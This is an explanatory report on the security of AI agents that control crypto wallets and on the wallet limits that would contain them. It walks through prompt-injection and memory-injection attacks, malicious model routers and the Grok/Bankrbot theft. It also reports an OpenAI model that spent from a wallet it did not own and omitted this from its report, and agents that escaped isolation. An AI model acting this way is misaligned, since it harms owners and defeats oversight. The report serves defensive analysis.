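Keeper systems can also repeat transactions. Chainlink's *Building Consumer Contracts* describes a scheduled CRE job that fails to pay someone 100 USDC because the contract has too little money. The job records the failure and is set to make up the payment on its next run. The forwarder keeps failed reports valid so that anyone can retry them after a temporary fault. Once someone adds funds, an attacker can resend the old report, and the recipient gets paid twice.

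Chainlink's remedy is to put the scheduled time in each report and have the contract reject any report whose time isn't later than that of the last one it accepted. Once Tuesday's payment has gone through, Monday's failed report can no longer run. But if the attacker resends Monday's report before Tuesday's run, the contract accepts both that report and Tuesday's make-up payment, which has a later time. Giving both attempts the same invoice number, and paying each number only once, would prevent the double payment in either order.

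The signatures also don't tie a report to one blockchain. A report meant for one blockchain could therefore trigger a payment on another where the owner has a similar contract, unless the report names its blockchain and the contract checks that name.

### Measurements of agents that run repeatedly

Public data can't show how often AI agents duplicate transactions or set off their own triggers, partly because the ledger doesn't record who or what made each decision. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labelled as AI, found that most agents don't execute trades on their own.

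Barton and colleagues had access to the agents' logs as well as the blockchain. Their other group was 3,505 real-money accounts that traded 12 speculative tokens on Base for 21 days in February and March 2026. The software activated each agent about every five minutes and let it buy, sell or do nothing. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same system, explains that the software also rejected invalid actions before they reached the blockchain.

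The agents ran 7.5 million times and took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, so about 96% of runs led to no transaction. Accounts still averaged about 86 actions each. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so swapping a full balance 30 times would consume half of it. The median account ended with 49.2% of its starting value, though falling token prices probably caused part of this loss.

The agents also tended to act together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a minute. All of them used the same language model and saw similar market data, so a single event could trigger many agents, which then reached the same conclusion. Each purchase raised the price for the next one.

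Barton and colleagues also report 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. These are weaker evidence of a chain reaction because the whole group averaged about 100 actions every ten minutes, so ten sales could easily coincide by chance.

Trading frequency was closely linked to liquidations in the Hyperliquid group. Trend-following agents at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents at lower settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Owners who chose the highest setting may also have wanted more risk, so the setting may not have caused the difference.

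That setting was not a firm limit either. When an owner's written strategy called for more trades, the Hyperliquid agents often traded far more than the setting allowed. The Base agents followed the setting more closely, but those on the lowest level still traded in 3.95% of runs when the written strategy called for activity, compared with 1.51% otherwise. An owner who wants a firm limit on trading frequency should therefore put it in the contract or the signing service.

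## How attackers make an agent misuse a valid permission

Barton and colleagues studied trading agents that nobody was trying to mislead. An attacker who misleads an agent doesn't need to steal a key, because the agent can already obtain valid signatures. The attacker only has to get it to request the wrong one. Enclaves and threshold signing keep the key secret, but they don't stop such a request if the signing policy allows it.

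Suppose the owner asks the lending agent to move 5,000 USDC into Pool B, and a thief wants to redirect the money. The thief could plant an instruction in a web page the agent reads, or put a false record in its memory. If the agent reaches its model through an intermediary, someone there could change the destination address after the model has written it. If the wallet takes orders from a second agent, the thief could manipulate that agent into ordering the transfer. These four attacks need different defences before the transaction is signed, but the same wallet limits apply to all of them.

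### Hostile text in the agent's input

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the owner's request and everything it fetches as a single stream of text. In several studies, the attacker never contacts the agent. One of them, *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), tested eighteen models, in some cases by planting a document in the agent's knowledge base for an ordinary user's question to retrieve.

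Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested a simple attack on a wallet agent in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study led from Princeton University. They used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and post on social media, and connected the agent to an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. When they replied to the agent on X asking for 0.001 ether, the agent sent it. The agent sent real ether when they repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network.

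In ElizaOS, separate code held the private key, and the model could only ask that code to make a transfer. This protected the key, but the model still had to decide which requests were genuine.

The researchers blocked the attack by placing outside text between markers and telling the model to treat it as data. That defence failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The agent's record of that transfer seems to have made the attacker's request look normal, and none of the defensive prompts the researchers tried on X stopped the attack in that case.

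A limit of 0.01 ether per payment would have allowed this transfer of 0.001 ether. A list of approved recipients would have blocked it, as long as the agent couldn't edit the list. The owner could also remove the agent's power to send funds, but Patlan and colleagues point out that an agent that can only receive money and read balances is of little use for trading.

### False entries in an agent's memory

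Many agents store past conversations and add relevant parts to the model's input later. Patlan and colleagues write the input at time t as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history. Ordinary prompt injection changes p or d. Memory injection changes h, so one successful attack can affect many later decisions, including decisions made for other people.

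The ElizaOS agent kept a single history for all its users and applications. On Discord, the researchers sent it a message that contained a made-up conversation and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. Later, when another user asked the agent on X to transfer ether, it sent the ether to the attacker's address. This test, too, ran on Sepolia.

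In a second experiment, the researchers assumed that an attacker could write directly to the agent's database. They added a false instruction about recipients, and the agent redirected a transfer on a test network of Cosmos, another blockchain system. Gaining write access to a database is harder than sending a chat message, but many ElizaOS agents store their memory with online services, where a misconfigured permission could expose it.

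In both experiments the user had asked for a payment, and the agent changed only the recipient. A spending cap high enough for the real payment would therefore also allow the theft. A list of approved recipients would work for someone who always pays the same few addresses, but an agent that pays new suppliers needs each address checked against a source other than its own memory. Giving each user a separate history would have stopped the attack from crossing from Discord to X, though a user could still corrupt their own history.

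### How often the memory attacks worked

To measure these attacks, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks. The main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attack cases. In one configuration, they placed the attacker's text in data the agent fetched during a task, and in the other, they placed it in the agent's retrieved memory. The last column below gives the wallet limit that would block the example, and is not part of the benchmark.

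| Area | Tasks | Attack cases | Example of the attacker's goal | Limit that would block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic blockchain actions | 25 | 50 | Turn a withdrawal into a deposit | A ban on the deposit function, if the owner never needs it |
| Trading | 78 | 390 | Trade a different token from the one requested | A list of approved tokens |
| Votes and digital collectibles | 32 | 124 | Change a vote in a blockchain organisation | A ban on the voting function |

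A spending cap does not prevent the changed vote, because voting moves no tokens. It may not help with the deposit either, since the owner's assets go to a service the owner already uses.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better. Attacks using text in fetched data almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories still achieved the attacker's goal in 55.1% of cases on the strongest model.

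The comparison favoured prompt injection in one respect, because the researchers wrapped the text in fetched data in persuasive language that used the user's and model's names, but introduced the false memories with a neutral phrase. However, the memory tests began with the false entry already stored and retrieved, so the 55.1% measures only what happens after an attacker has managed to corrupt the memory.

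Defensive prompts, which told the model to be careful, helped a great deal against hostile data but much less against false memories. One prompt told the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction. Some false memories contained a claim that the user had already approved the action, and agents often went ahead. The model processes a rule in a prompt as text alongside its memories, so a false memory can override the rule. If the signing service asks the owner directly, approval doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

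Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 ordinary requests. In a test of 121 attacks on 31 single-step tasks, the number that succeeded fell from 103 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%). The agent still did what the user wanted in 85.1% of attacks, up from 44.6%, so the model hadn't become safer simply by refusing to act.

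These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy. The training examples and the tests used the same general kind of attack, and the results don't show how the model would perform on longer tasks or against an attacker who had studied its defences. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to the models that run wallets in late 2026. The Bankr thefts described below are more recent, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

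### Messages altered between the model and the wallet

Many developers reach language models through a router, a service that offers one connection to several model providers. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider. The router's operator can therefore read and change everything that passes through.

If the model correctly writes a call to deposit 5,000 USDC in Pool B, a dishonest router can replace the pool's address with a thief's. The altered call has the right format, so the agent's software builds a transaction from it. That transaction will match the altered call, so a check comparing the two will pass. Using a model that resists manipulation doesn't prevent this, because the router changes the address after the model writes it.

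*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reports a University of California study of 428 routers. The researchers bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen touched the researchers' decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one used the researchers' private key to take ether.

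Nine of the 428 routers, about 2%, altered tool calls. This shows that some operators do so, but the sample can't be used to estimate a rate for routers in general, especially those that large companies buy under contract. The figure also doesn't show how many payments were altered. "Touching" a credential could mean anything from testing whether it works to serious abuse.

Other accounts of the study give different totals. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) says that 18 routers abused credentials, which matches the 17 plus the one that took ether. In a post on X, reproduced in MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge*, Shou wrote of 26 routers, probably the sum of 9 and 17. He also wrote that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. The abstract describes only the theft from the researchers' own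 key, so the $500,000 claim needs separate evidence.

Two of the routers tried to avoid detection. One began making changes only after 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions where the agent ran commands without asking anyone, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. An owner who tests a router with a few small payments could easily see nothing wrong.

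Attackers can also compromise a router run by an honest operator. In March 2026, according to Help Net Security, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used router, by getting its software to install a hostile package. The code could read every request and response on the affected systems. Requests may also pass through several routers in a row, and the developer knows only about the nearest one.

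Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy services that other people could route requests through, to see how traffic could reach an attacker. The decoys received 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and those sessions exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of them, the agent was already running without approval for each command, so an altered command could have run before anyone saw it.

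*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026, tested 400 malicious samples on the newer agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The samples ranged from crude replacement of the model's answer to polished text that resembled its usual output. The attacks were particularly effective in the most autonomous mode. These are coding agents, but a wallet agent that pays without asking for approval is in a similar position.

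If the router changes the recipient of a payment, a contract or signing service can still reject an address that isn't on the owner's list. It must check the final transaction against a list that didn't come through the router. If the router instead raises an approved deposit from 500 to 5,000 USDC, only a cap on the amount can stop it.

The stolen ether is a different case because the router's operator had the private key itself. No signing policy could have stopped that theft, though if the stolen key had been a session key, the contract's limits would still have applied. An agent should never put either kind of key in text it sends to a model.

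Liu and colleagues also tested checks that developers can run on their own machines. One blocks any tool call that a policy doesn't allow, another looks for unusual calls, and a third keeps a log that nobody can edit undetected. None can show that the response an agent receives matches the model's output, because model providers don't sign their responses in a way the agent can verify.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the part of the router that handles messages inside a hardware enclave. The agent's encrypted connection would end in the enclave, and attestation would let the agent check which code was running there. The router's operator could then neither read nor alter the traffic. Connecting directly to the model provider is simpler and removes the router, but developers lose the single connection that made the router attractive. Neither measure prevents a harmful call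 that the model itself wrote, perhaps after reading a hostile web page.

### The theft from Grok's wallet on 4 May 2026

Bankr is a service whose agent, Bankrbot, trades and sends tokens in response to plain-language commands, including public posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so it had created one for the account of Grok, the AI model that xAI runs on X.

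CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* give broadly the same account of the theft:

1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token. BeInCrypto says that this switched on the wallet's full transfer powers, while CryptoSlate treats it as only part of the explanation.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
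3. Grok decoded it in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked for a transfer.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address on Base.

Bankr confirmed that prompt injection had caused Grok to give it a transfer instruction. The use of Morse code is less certain, because the attacker's post disappeared and CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions of it. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, repeats the Morse code claim, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent evidence.

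Bankr's rule was that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. The command was authentic under that rule because it came from Grok's account. The rule makes sense when the account holder writes every post, but it fails when a model writes them and any stranger can influence what they say. Grok may have only decoded a Morse code puzzle in public, which is harmless unless another program spends money based on the result.

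Bankr also said that it didn't hold the wallet's keys, although BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Either way, the attacker didn't need to steal the key.

An older version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said the company lost the block when it rewrote the agent and has since added a stronger one. Blocking one account by name is a fragile defence because an attacker can look for another AI account that repeats what people tell it.

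A list of approved recipients would have stopped the theft, as long as a gift or a public post couldn't change the list. A dollar limit would have prevented most of the loss. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now gives default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 over 24 hours. BeInCrypto values the stolen tokens at about $174,000, roughly 350 times that amount, so such a limit either wasn't in force on Grok's wallet or didn't count DRB.

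Some of Bankr's other controls would not have stopped the transfer. Its option to block raw contract calls still allows named operations such as swaps, and a token transfer is a similarly routine operation. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* describes a read-only setting for API keys, the credentials that other software uses to reach the agent. This command arrived as a reply on X, so the setting wouldn't have applied.

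Bankr also offers a switch that stops its agent from acting on replies on X, which would have blocked the transfer. CryptoSlate says account owners already had the switch, while BeInCrypto says Bankr introduced it afterwards. 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. An optional setting gives little protection to a wallet that a service creates automatically and nobody manages, so the switch would have needed to be on by default.

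### The theft from 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bankr had temporarily locked the system and promised to repay all lost funds, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto* (2026). The announcement gave no cause.

Many reports nevertheless blamed another interaction between Grok and Bankrbot. That explanation comes mainly from Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, who said the theft "seems like" a combination of attacks on the two agents, similar to the earlier one (AMBCrypto, 2026). His post, reproduced in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026), shows that he took the explanation from a reply by the @bankrbot account.

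This is weak evidence because the same account posts both the company's announcements and the agent's automatic answers, so a language model may have written the reply rather than someone who had investigated. A model asked about a theft at Bankr could easily have repeated the story of 4 May.

The explanation also doesn't show how Grok's replies could have emptied 14 other people's wallets. Under Bankr's rule, a reply from Grok's account should control only Grok's wallet, so emptying the others would have required a further flaw that the reports don't identify.

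Some details fit stolen keys better. One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, said he saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones with a new recovery phrase on a clean device, and check their computers and phones for malware. Bankr might have given this advice as a precaution whatever the cause, which remains uncertain.

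The published amounts are easy to confuse because they describe different things.

| Amount | What it describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $174,000 | DRB taken from Grok's wallet on 4 May | BeInCrypto |
| $155,000 to $200,000 | The same DRB | CryptoSlate |
| At least $170,000 | Total loss from the 14 wallets | The Merkle |
| Up to $150,000 | Loss from a single wallet, according to users | Bitcoinist |
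| $440,000 | Cryptocurrency held at three addresses linked to the attacker | Bitcoinist, citing Yu Xian |

Bitcoinist says nobody had confirmed a total for the 14 wallets. The Merkle's figure should be treated with particular caution, because its article may have confused the two cases. It describes Morse code as part of the later theft, and the reported losses are close. The $440,000 isn't a loss figure, since the addresses could also have held money from elsewhere.

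The 4 May figures do not account for any recovered funds. Bankr said 80% of the funds came back, which would leave about $35,000 missing at BeInCrypto's valuation. A group representing DRB holders called the case theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details.

The limits that would have helped the 14 owners depend on how the thief got in. If the thief gave orders through Bankr's agent, a daily limit of $500 per owner would have capped the combined loss at $7,000 in the first 24 hours, and a list of approved recipients could have prevented the loss entirely. If the thief had the private keys, neither Bankr's limits nor its decision to lock the system could have stopped the withdrawals. Only rules in a smart account's code that the stolen keys couldn't change would still have restricted them.

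### Resistant models and untrusted models

Model developers try to reduce these attacks by training models to ignore hostile instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that such training can't be enough. It recommends that developers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it, much as an operating system restricts a program that might be malicious.

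The researchers base their case against relying on resistance partly on history. For years, attackers repeatedly found ways around the defences proposed for image-recognition models. The paper reports the same pattern with language models, where attackers who adapt to a defence keep succeeding without much more effort. The researchers therefore conjecture that persistent attackers will always be able to evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This has not been proved, and better training could still make attacks much rarer.

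Rare failures still matter when an attacker can try again cheaply. In the Princeton-led study, the trained model gave in to 1.7% of the attacks. If each new attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.983^100 ≈ 82%

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that rejects one message may reject every similar one, which lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. Training makes a theft less likely, and a wallet limit of $500 a day caps the first day's loss at $500 however many attempts succeed.

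In the design that the paper recommends, a small trusted program called a reference monitor checks every action against a policy before it happens. In an agent's wallet, a signing service or the account's contract can do this job. Three of the paper's principles bear directly on the cases above:

- An agent should have only the permissions its task needs. Grok's wallet had no evident need to send 3 billion tokens to a stranger.
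- The monitor must check every request, whichever way it arrives. A rule that covers API keys but not replies on X leaves a way around it.
- Outside content must not be able to widen the agent's permissions. If BeInCrypto is right about the membership token, the attacker expanded the wallet's powers by sending it a gift.

The monitor must also withstand a hostile agent. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. This is another reason to run a signing service separately from the agent.

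The researchers support their position with eleven real attacks on agents, mostly coding tools and chat assistants. In one, hidden text in a code file got Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through the network command ping. The tool required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had allowed ping without approval. The case supports checks outside the model, but it also shows that such a check can fail if its list of allowed commands includes one that can leak data. The researchers chose the eleven attacks and explained afterwards how their principles could have stopped them, which is easier than stopping a new attack.

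All eleven involved information going somewhere it shouldn't, and most wallets have no limit on that. The paper suggests labelling data by its source and tracking where it goes. A wallet could then refuse to pay an address that came from a web page or a stranger's post unless the owner approved it. On 4 May, such a label would have marked the transfer as a stranger's request even though it arrived from Grok's account. However, a language model mixes all its inputs, so nobody can yet reliably trace an address in its output back to a source. A wallet can avoid part of the problem by taking recipients only from the owner's saved list.

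When a system treats the model as untrusted, the model's resistance to manipulation still matters. An attacker can do harm within the policy, for example through repeated swaps that each pass the slippage check, and the owner then depends on the model to refuse.

Writing a policy in advance is also harder for an agent than for a phone app. An app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an owner may give an agent a new task every day. The paper considers having software turn the owner's request into formal rules, and says that such rules would need formal verification. As with Algithami's intent schema, checking that the rules match what the owner meant remains an open problem. If the agent's model writes the rules after reading outside text, an attacker may be able to use that text to influence the limits as well as the transaction. An owner who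 sets the limits before the agent reads anything avoids this, but will have to change them whenever the agent needs a new pool or recipient.

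## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

An agent can send an unwanted transaction even when nobody has tried to manipulate it. It may misread the owner's request, or understand the request but rely on a wrong balance, unit or price. It may also recognise that it lacks permission and go ahead anyway to finish its task. Wallet limits can reduce the damage from misreadings and false beliefs, but not when an agent uses a key that its owner never gave it, as an OpenAI model did in June 2026.

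### Requests that leave the transaction open

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a wallet agent that has carried out 108 operations with real funds since April 2026. Before signing, the agent must determine the wallet, blockchain, address, asset and amount. "Swap 200 USDT on Ethereum to BTC" specifies most of these, but "Move my stables somewhere safer" specifies almost none, leaving open which stablecoins to move, how much, and what counts as safe. Yin argues that the agent should ask the user for the missing details, but many benchmarks score a plausible guess as a success and a refusal as a failure.

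Yin's wallet shows a preview and prepares the signing key only after the user confirms it. Together with six other rules, this is meant to guarantee that

R ∈ {∅, {τ}}

where τ is the previewed transaction and R is the collection of transactions that actually take effect. Either nothing happens, or the previewed transaction happens exactly once. The proof assumes that the code follows the rules, and at one point it didn't. The software received the word "false" in the confirmation field and converted it to "true", so an unconfirmed request could reach the signer. Many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, which makes this an easy mistake.

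The guarantee also doesn't cover a preview that misrepresents the request. A person can catch that error, but nobody checks the preview when the agent runs on a schedule. In Yin's example, an agent with permission to use the transfer tool misreads "send one" as "send ten". The permission covers the tool without limiting the amount, so the transfer goes through. A cap of five units would block it, but would still let the agent send three units instead of one.

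Yin tested four models on 60 prompts designed to provoke known faults, with and without the wallet's protections.

| Model | Passed without protections | Passed with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7% | 36.8%, on a smaller sample |

The unprotected test recorded only whether the model tried to use a tool that moves money, and then stopped, so these figures don't mean that an unprotected Claude agent would lose money on 90% of requests. Gemini did better on this test largely because it declined to use such tools on 46 of the 60 prompts. A refusal or a clarifying question counted as a pass whenever the request shouldn't have succeeded, and Yin didn't measure how often the agents refused ordinary requests. Yin also built the wallet, and nobody else can check the numbers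 yet because Yin hasn't released the prompts or results.

### Wrong balances, units and prices

Choosing the wrong wallet was the second most common fault in Yin's records. Users often have several wallets, and the agent picked one that didn't hold the money. In other cases, it used a cached balance that lagged behind the blockchain, or concluded that the user had no account on an exchange and kept saying so after the problem had been fixed. These mistakes often end in a failed transaction or a refusal. The costly case was a swap of 200 USDT that the agent repeated after its software wrongly reported a failure.

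Unit errors can do more damage in an approval than in a transfer. USDC has six decimal places, but many other tokens have 18, and an agent that uses 18 for USDC makes every amount a trillion times too large. A transfer of that size reverts because the account doesn't hold enough USDC, but an approval succeeds because an allowance can exceed the balance. An agent asked to approve 5,000 USDC would therefore grant an effectively unlimited allowance.

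In *EVM-QuestBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models turn a written instruction into the right transaction. They ran 20 models five times each on a copy of BNB Smart Chain, with 62 single-step tasks, such as a transfer or a swap, and 45 longer ones. The model never saw the private key. The test software signed the model's transaction and compared the result with the instruction, allowing an error of 0.1% for transfers and 5% for swaps.

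| Model | Single-step tasks passed, of 62 | Multi-step tasks passed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.6 (59%) | 37.6 (84%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 (56%) | 41.0 (91%) |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 (51%) | 38.0 (84%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8 (40%) | 13.0 (29%) |

The best models did better on the longer tasks than on the single-step ones, probably because of how the test worked. A single-step task gave the model one attempt and no feedback, while a longer task let it check balances, see the result of each transaction and try again. Longer tasks were also scored only on the final result. An owner can give an agent similar feedback by letting it query the ledger and simulate a transaction before signing.

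Imprecise instructions were rarely the cause, as three other models rated 90.1% of the templates as precise. Yang and colleagues name faulty calldata, unit conversion and missing approvals as common causes of failure, but they published only total scores, so the share due to each is unknown. Many failures would have cost only gas. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

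*DeFiFlowBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn written requests into automated DeFi workflows, found a mistake that a slippage limit doesn't catch. Three ordinary ways of prompting the models each produced 14 to 19 swaps large enough to move the price by more than the benchmark allows. The swaps still met their minimum return because the software calculated it from a quote that already included this price movement.

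Suppose an agent sells 25 ether to the earlier pool of 100 ether and 300,000 USDC. The pool quotes 60,000 USDC, and a 1% slippage limit sets the minimum at 59,400. The trade passes this limit, although 25 ether would be worth $75,000 at the starting price of $3,000. The owner needs a minimum based on a price from before the trade, or a cap on the trade's size relative to the pool.

Explicitly telling the models to avoid unsafe trades eliminated unsafe swaps in the test, but only 33% of Gemini's workflows and 7% of GPT's then passed the benchmark's broader safety check. Some simpler programs also made no unsafe swaps, but only because they never produced a trade that could run.

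### The memecoin transfer of February 2026

On 20 February 2026, the developer Nik Pash announced that he had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and would give it its own X account. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that he told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token with no purpose beyond its theme) named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply.

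Two days later, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent tried to send roughly that value in LOBSTAR but sent its entire LOBSTAR balance, which ChainCatcher puts at 52,439,283 tokens.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) blames the agent's loss of memory rather than an attack. The agent's software crashed because a tool's name exceeded 200 characters. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the crash bypassed this step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It relearned its habit of buying about $300 of LOBSTAR and giving it to someone who asked for money, but not that it already owned 5% of the supply. After making one such purchase, it checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed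 it had just bought them all.

ChainCatcher also reports a rival theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation is more convincing because the agent sent its entire balance. A decimal error would have emptied the wallet only if the balance happened to be exactly a thousand times the intended gift. The figure of 52,439 may have been derived by dividing the amount sent by a thousand.

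Pash had access to the agent's logs, but he also had an interest in the story. Trading in LOBSTAR earned fees for the agent's wallet, and he says the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of that day. Some traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt, and the published evidence doesn't rule that out.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to the agent misreading the request. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its own balance, so a clearer request wouldn't have helped. In that case, the agent could have avoided the mistaken transfer by recording its balance before the purchase and sending only the increase.

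The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. SolanaFloor and OECD both give $441,000. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* puts their value at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and about $442,000 after the publicity raised the price. The agent's own post, which ForkLog reproduces, also mentions a quarter of a million dollars. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once. A slower sale might have raised more, but $40,000 is the best evidence of what the tokens could sell for that day.

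### Which cap would have stopped the transfer

At the $250,000 valuation, $320 would have bought about 67,000 LOBSTAR. A cap of 100,000 LOBSTAR per transfer would therefore have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual transfer, which was 524 times the cap.

| Limit | Intended gift | Actual transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 LOBSTAR per transfer | Allowed | Blocked |
| $500 per transfer, at the market price | Allowed | Blocked, if the wallet has a price for LOBSTAR |
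| 5 SOL per transfer, with no limit on other tokens | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approved recipients only | Blocked | Blocked |

A cap in tokens is the simplest because it needs no price feed, and the price of a two-day-old memecoin is easy to manipulate. But the owner can only set the cap after the token appears, and this token arrived unsolicited. A safer default is to block transfers of any token without a cap.

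A cap per transfer might not have been enough either. The agent believed it was giving away the tokens it had just bought, so after a rejection it might have sent them in 525 smaller transfers. Adding a daily cap of 500,000 LOBSTAR would have limited the first day's loss to less than 1% of the tokens. The Ethereum contracts described earlier couldn't have enforced these caps because the wallet was on Solana, but a signing service could have.

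### How an OpenAI model used someone else's test wallet

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was working on a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading app. Its task included replacing placeholder addresses with working contracts on Ethereum's Sepolia test network, according to an OpenAI report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. The model could deploy new contracts if it found no suitable ones. Deployment costs gas, which on Sepolia is paid in test ether. Test ether has little real-world value, and developers usually get it free from services called faucets.

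According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from an account it found itself. The model tried to get funds from the faucets and failed, then wrote a script that used publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that wallet software uses to calculate private keys, and one phrase can produce many accounts. Developers publish some phrases for testing, so anyone can calculate the keys and use whatever the accounts contain.

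The script checked 362 addresses and found one with enough test ether. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning about whether using a publicly known key was ethical. Its conclusion was that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia ether had no value. The model then signed the deployment with that account's key. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model moved no ether to another wallet, so the account lost only the network fees.

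The model's final report described the finished work but left out the account and the spending. OpenAI found out 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

Press accounts disagree about how much the model understood. Engadget says that the model hid the spending, while Tom's Hardware suggests that it probably didn't realise it was doing anything wrong. The second view is hard to accept, because the model raised the question of permission in its recorded reasoning before it acted. The quoted passages show that the model left out the spending but not why, so they don't establish that it meant to deceive.

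OpenAI was concerned that the model substituted its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission. Many developers would see little harm in spending worthless tokens from an account whose key is public, but the model's judgement could be wrong where more is at stake. The argument that "anyone could take it" also applies to accounts with leaked keys that hold real money. However, the model relied partly on the tokens having no value, so the case doesn't show that it would have taken real money.

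### Keys outside the permission

A wallet limit applies only to the permission that the owner granted. If OpenAI had given the model a smart account with a small amount of test ether and a session key with a tight spending cap, the model could still have run the same script and signed with the other account's key when the ether ran out. The smart account's code would not have run, and a signing service would have received no request to check. A tight cap could even give an agent a reason to look for money elsewhere.

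Key isolation deals with part of this problem. The owner keeps every other private key, recovery phrase and login where the agent can't read them, ideally on a different machine. This matters especially for coding agents, because developers often leave deployment keys in project files. But key isolation wouldn't have prevented the Sepolia case, because the recovery phrases were public and OpenAI couldn't remove them from the internet or from what the model had learned.

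Network restrictions could have prevented it. The agent's machine could be limited to sending transactions through a gateway that works out the signer's address from each signature and rejects any transaction the owner's account did not sign. For a UserOperation, the gateway would check which account the request names. The agent must have no other route to the blockchain, since many public websites forward any signed transaction. OpenAI went further and added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar tests, and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model gets online. A trading agent needs current prices, so its owner would have to allow a short list of sites instead.

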